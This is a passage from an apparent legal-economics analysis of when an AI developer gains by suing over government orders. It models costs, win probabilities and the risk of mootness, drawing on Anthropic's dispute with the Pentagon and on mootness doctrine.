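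The value of a victory is also easy to overstate. After Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon could still rely on its second statute. A developer that defeated a licence requirement for foreign users might likewise face a narrower order covering model weights or particular accounts. If a win reduced the chance of a later order only to 0.15, the developer would need a 0.83 chance of winning to justify the suit.

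A defeat might do less damage than the example assumes, because the court's review would be so narrow that the next developer could argue that its own case was different. The 90 for suing is also a guess, and it would differ from company to company. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, so it may have had less goodwill left to lose than OpenAI, but its share sale was under way, which gave it more reason to want good relations with the government.

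### How a withdrawn order changes the choice

The example assumes that the court reaches a decision. When an order lasts only 18 days, the government may withdraw it before the court rules, making the case moot. The developer then pays for the suit without getting a ruling, and the developer's chance of receiving a later order is presumably the same as if it had obeyed.

If there is an even chance that the order ends this way after the developer has spent the full 90, suing pays only if the developer's chance of winning a completed case is above 0.84. If the chance of an early end is above 0.64, suing never pays, even for a developer certain to win. Both thresholds are easier to meet if the case ends early enough to save money. If a moot case cost 30 instead of 90, an even chance of mootness would raise the required chance of winning from 0.64 to about 0.71.

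Officials can also choose which cases become moot. If Commerce acted like Galanter's insurer and lifted the order whenever it was going to lose, only the cases it won would produce rulings. In the example, suing would then cost a developer at least 490, however strong its case, while obeying would cost 400. A court could prevent this by applying the exceptions to mootness, and *Fikre* gives developers some hope that one would.

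The threat of a lawsuit might still save the developer part of the initial 100 if it persuaded officials to lift the first order sooner. Nobody has shown that Legion's suit had this effect in June, since Anthropic's staff had already been negotiating in Washington for more than a week when Legion filed it.

Hegseth never withdrew the designation in the Pentagon case, so Anthropic's claim did not become moot during the months that two courts needed to rule. A developer is most likely to get a ruling on an export order if officials leave it in force that long, but that is also when obeying it costs the most.
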